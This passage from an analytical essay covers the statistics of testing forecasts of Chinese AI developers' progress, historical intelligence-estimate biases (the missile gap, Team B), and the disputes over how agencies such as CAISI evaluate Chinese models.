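The file improved the score by 0.33. If Birch had missed the date, the score would have been 0.09 without the file and 0.36 with it, which is worse by 0.27. A single question therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the file makes forecasts more accurate.

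The organiser has to average the differences over many questions. Suppose the file improves the score by 0.05 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% margin of error must shrink to 0.05 before a gain of that size stands out from chance:

n = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 138

So the test takes about 140 independent questions. Even then it could easily miss a real effect, because the measured gain will fall below 0.05 about half the time. The organiser needs about 280 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

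Questions about the same model are not independent. If Birch's training run fails, Birch may miss its release date, test score and price target together. Suppose the questions come in groups of five about one model, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3. Then 140 questions give only as much information as about 64 independent ones. The organiser would need about 300 questions to get as much information as 140 independent ones would give.

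A gain of 0.05 may also be optimistic. If the forecasts without the file score 0.20, that gain is a 25% improvement, well above what training achieved in the tournaments. A 10% improvement would be 0.02, which would take more than 860 questions to detect with the same standard deviation. The real number might be lower, because a file that changes the forecasts less also makes the differences vary less.

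Narrower questions that resolve sooner make such numbers possible. An organiser who asks one question a year about whether China has caught up will never collect enough. Asking four questions a month about each of 12 developers produces 144 questions in three months.

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Will Z.ai release GLM-5.5 by 31 March 2027? | Judgements of how the company handles delays and scarce compute |
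| Will vLLM support Z.ai's next model on the day of release? | The score for engineering reliability |
| Will outside evaluators come within two points of Moonshot's published score? | The same score, for another company |
| Will Alibaba's next large Qwen model beat the score predicted from its compute? | Judgements about the loss of its technical leader |
| Will DeepSeek's next author list mark more than five new departures? | Whether analysts can track the staff |

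Some of these questions are easy to answer but less useful. A forecaster may predict staff departures from DeepSeek very well and still learn nothing about its next model, so the organiser should report results for capability separately from results for staff and release dates.

Asking for the exact score also provides more information per release than asking a yes-or-no question. With a threshold of 60, scores of 61 and 90 count the same, while a numerical forecast shows how far off each group was. Averaging five people's answers within each group also helps. If this cuts the standard deviation of the differences from 0.3 to 0.2, the basic requirement falls from about 140 questions to 62. The organiser should fix the number of questions in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the staff file seems to help will often be stopping when the results are favourable by chance.

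There appears to be no public set of scored forecasts of Chinese developers' progress in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025, RAND expected China to remain at least a close second. That has held up so far, but RAND gave no probability and did not define "close", so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score. The reported delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are a good opportunity to start such a set, because an assessor can publish probabilities for several release dates now and score them during 2027.

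### The missile gap and Team B

Averaging many estimates reduces noise, but it can't remove a bias that the estimators share. To find a bias, an assessor has to look at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate gave the Soviets 50 to 100 operational launchers. The Air Force dissented because it thought the number was higher, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. By September, with better satellite photographs, the agencies had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower still, and the United States was ahead.

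These disagreements followed the services' interests. The Air Force was asking for more bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Army and Navy therefore had a motive too, but their estimates were nearly right. Knowing an estimator's interests helps predict which way an error is likely to go, but finding out whether there was an error requires comparing the estimate with the outcome.

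Mellers and colleagues report that the tournament forecasters closest to the group's average are often among the most accurate, so an organiser can pick out good forecasters before the answers are known. This method works badly when most of the group shares a mistake, as happened with the missile gap. In June 1961, it would have given the Army and the Navy low ratings.

In 1976 the CIA tried to correct the opposite error. Critics said that its analysts underestimated Soviet ambitions, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders review the same evidence. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, Team B, which accused the agency of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. In Team B's view, CIA analysts assumed that Soviet leaders, like American leaders, wanted only to deter a nuclear war.

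Mirror-imaging is a real mistake. Arthur Compton made a version of it in 1942 when he assumed that Germany would pursue a bomb as the Americans had. But Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, a claim that no evidence could have counted against. A CIA review in 1989 concluded that the agency's own estimates from the mid-1970s onwards had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces were modernising, so Team B had argued for a change in the wrong direction.

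A second team can still be useful. Bush's outsiders were mostly people who already thought the CIA was too soft, so a better exercise would include critics from both sides. Each team should also give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known.

Assessors can test for mirror-imaging in the same way. American forecasters could predict Chinese developers' choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights or how to divide their chips. If the forecasters' mistakes lean towards what an American company would have done, they are probably mirror-imaging.

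### Interests in estimates of AI developers

Most people who publish estimates of Chinese AI have an interest in the answer. Some have interests that pull in both directions.

| Source | Interest | Likely error in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who introduced export controls | Showing that the controls work | Too long |
| Officials who want tighter controls or larger budgets | Showing that the danger is growing | Too short |
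| American developers | Attracting customers, but also winning government support | Too long in marketing, too short in policy papers |
| Chinese developers | Attracting customers and investors | Too short |
| Chip companies that want to sell to China | Showing that controls don't stop Chinese progress | Too short |
| Investors | Raising the value of what they own | Depends on their holdings |

Assessors should write down the direction of error they expect before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a motive for any error afterwards. The test uses signed errors (forecast lag minus measured lag). Suppose an agency forecasts the lag of 12 future Chinese models, and its forecasts are too high by two months on average, with a standard deviation of three months. The 95% confidence interval for its average error is about 0.1 to 3.9 months. That would be fairly good evidence that the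 agency exaggerates the lag, though it wouldn't show whether the cause was politics or a bad method.

The Decoder contrasted CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro with the steadier gap on Artificial Analysis's index, and added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cited CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published in 2025, as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench, the held-out test on which V4 did badly.

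The best defence of CAISI is its published procedure. It chose its benchmarks in advance and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left out the prices. Two months later, CAISI reported a shorter Chinese lag of six months. The British institute's cyber tests also showed a lag, though a somewhat shorter one.

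Choosing tests in advance doesn't fully answer the charge of bias, because an evaluator can choose tests on which it expects a rival to do badly. The steady gap on Artificial Analysis's index doesn't prove bias, since the organisations use different tests and scales. CAISI could settle much of this by recalculating the lag nine times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. If the result stayed near eight months, the choice of any one test would matter little. CAISI could also let the British institute run PortBench on its own servers, and publish old questions after replacing them.
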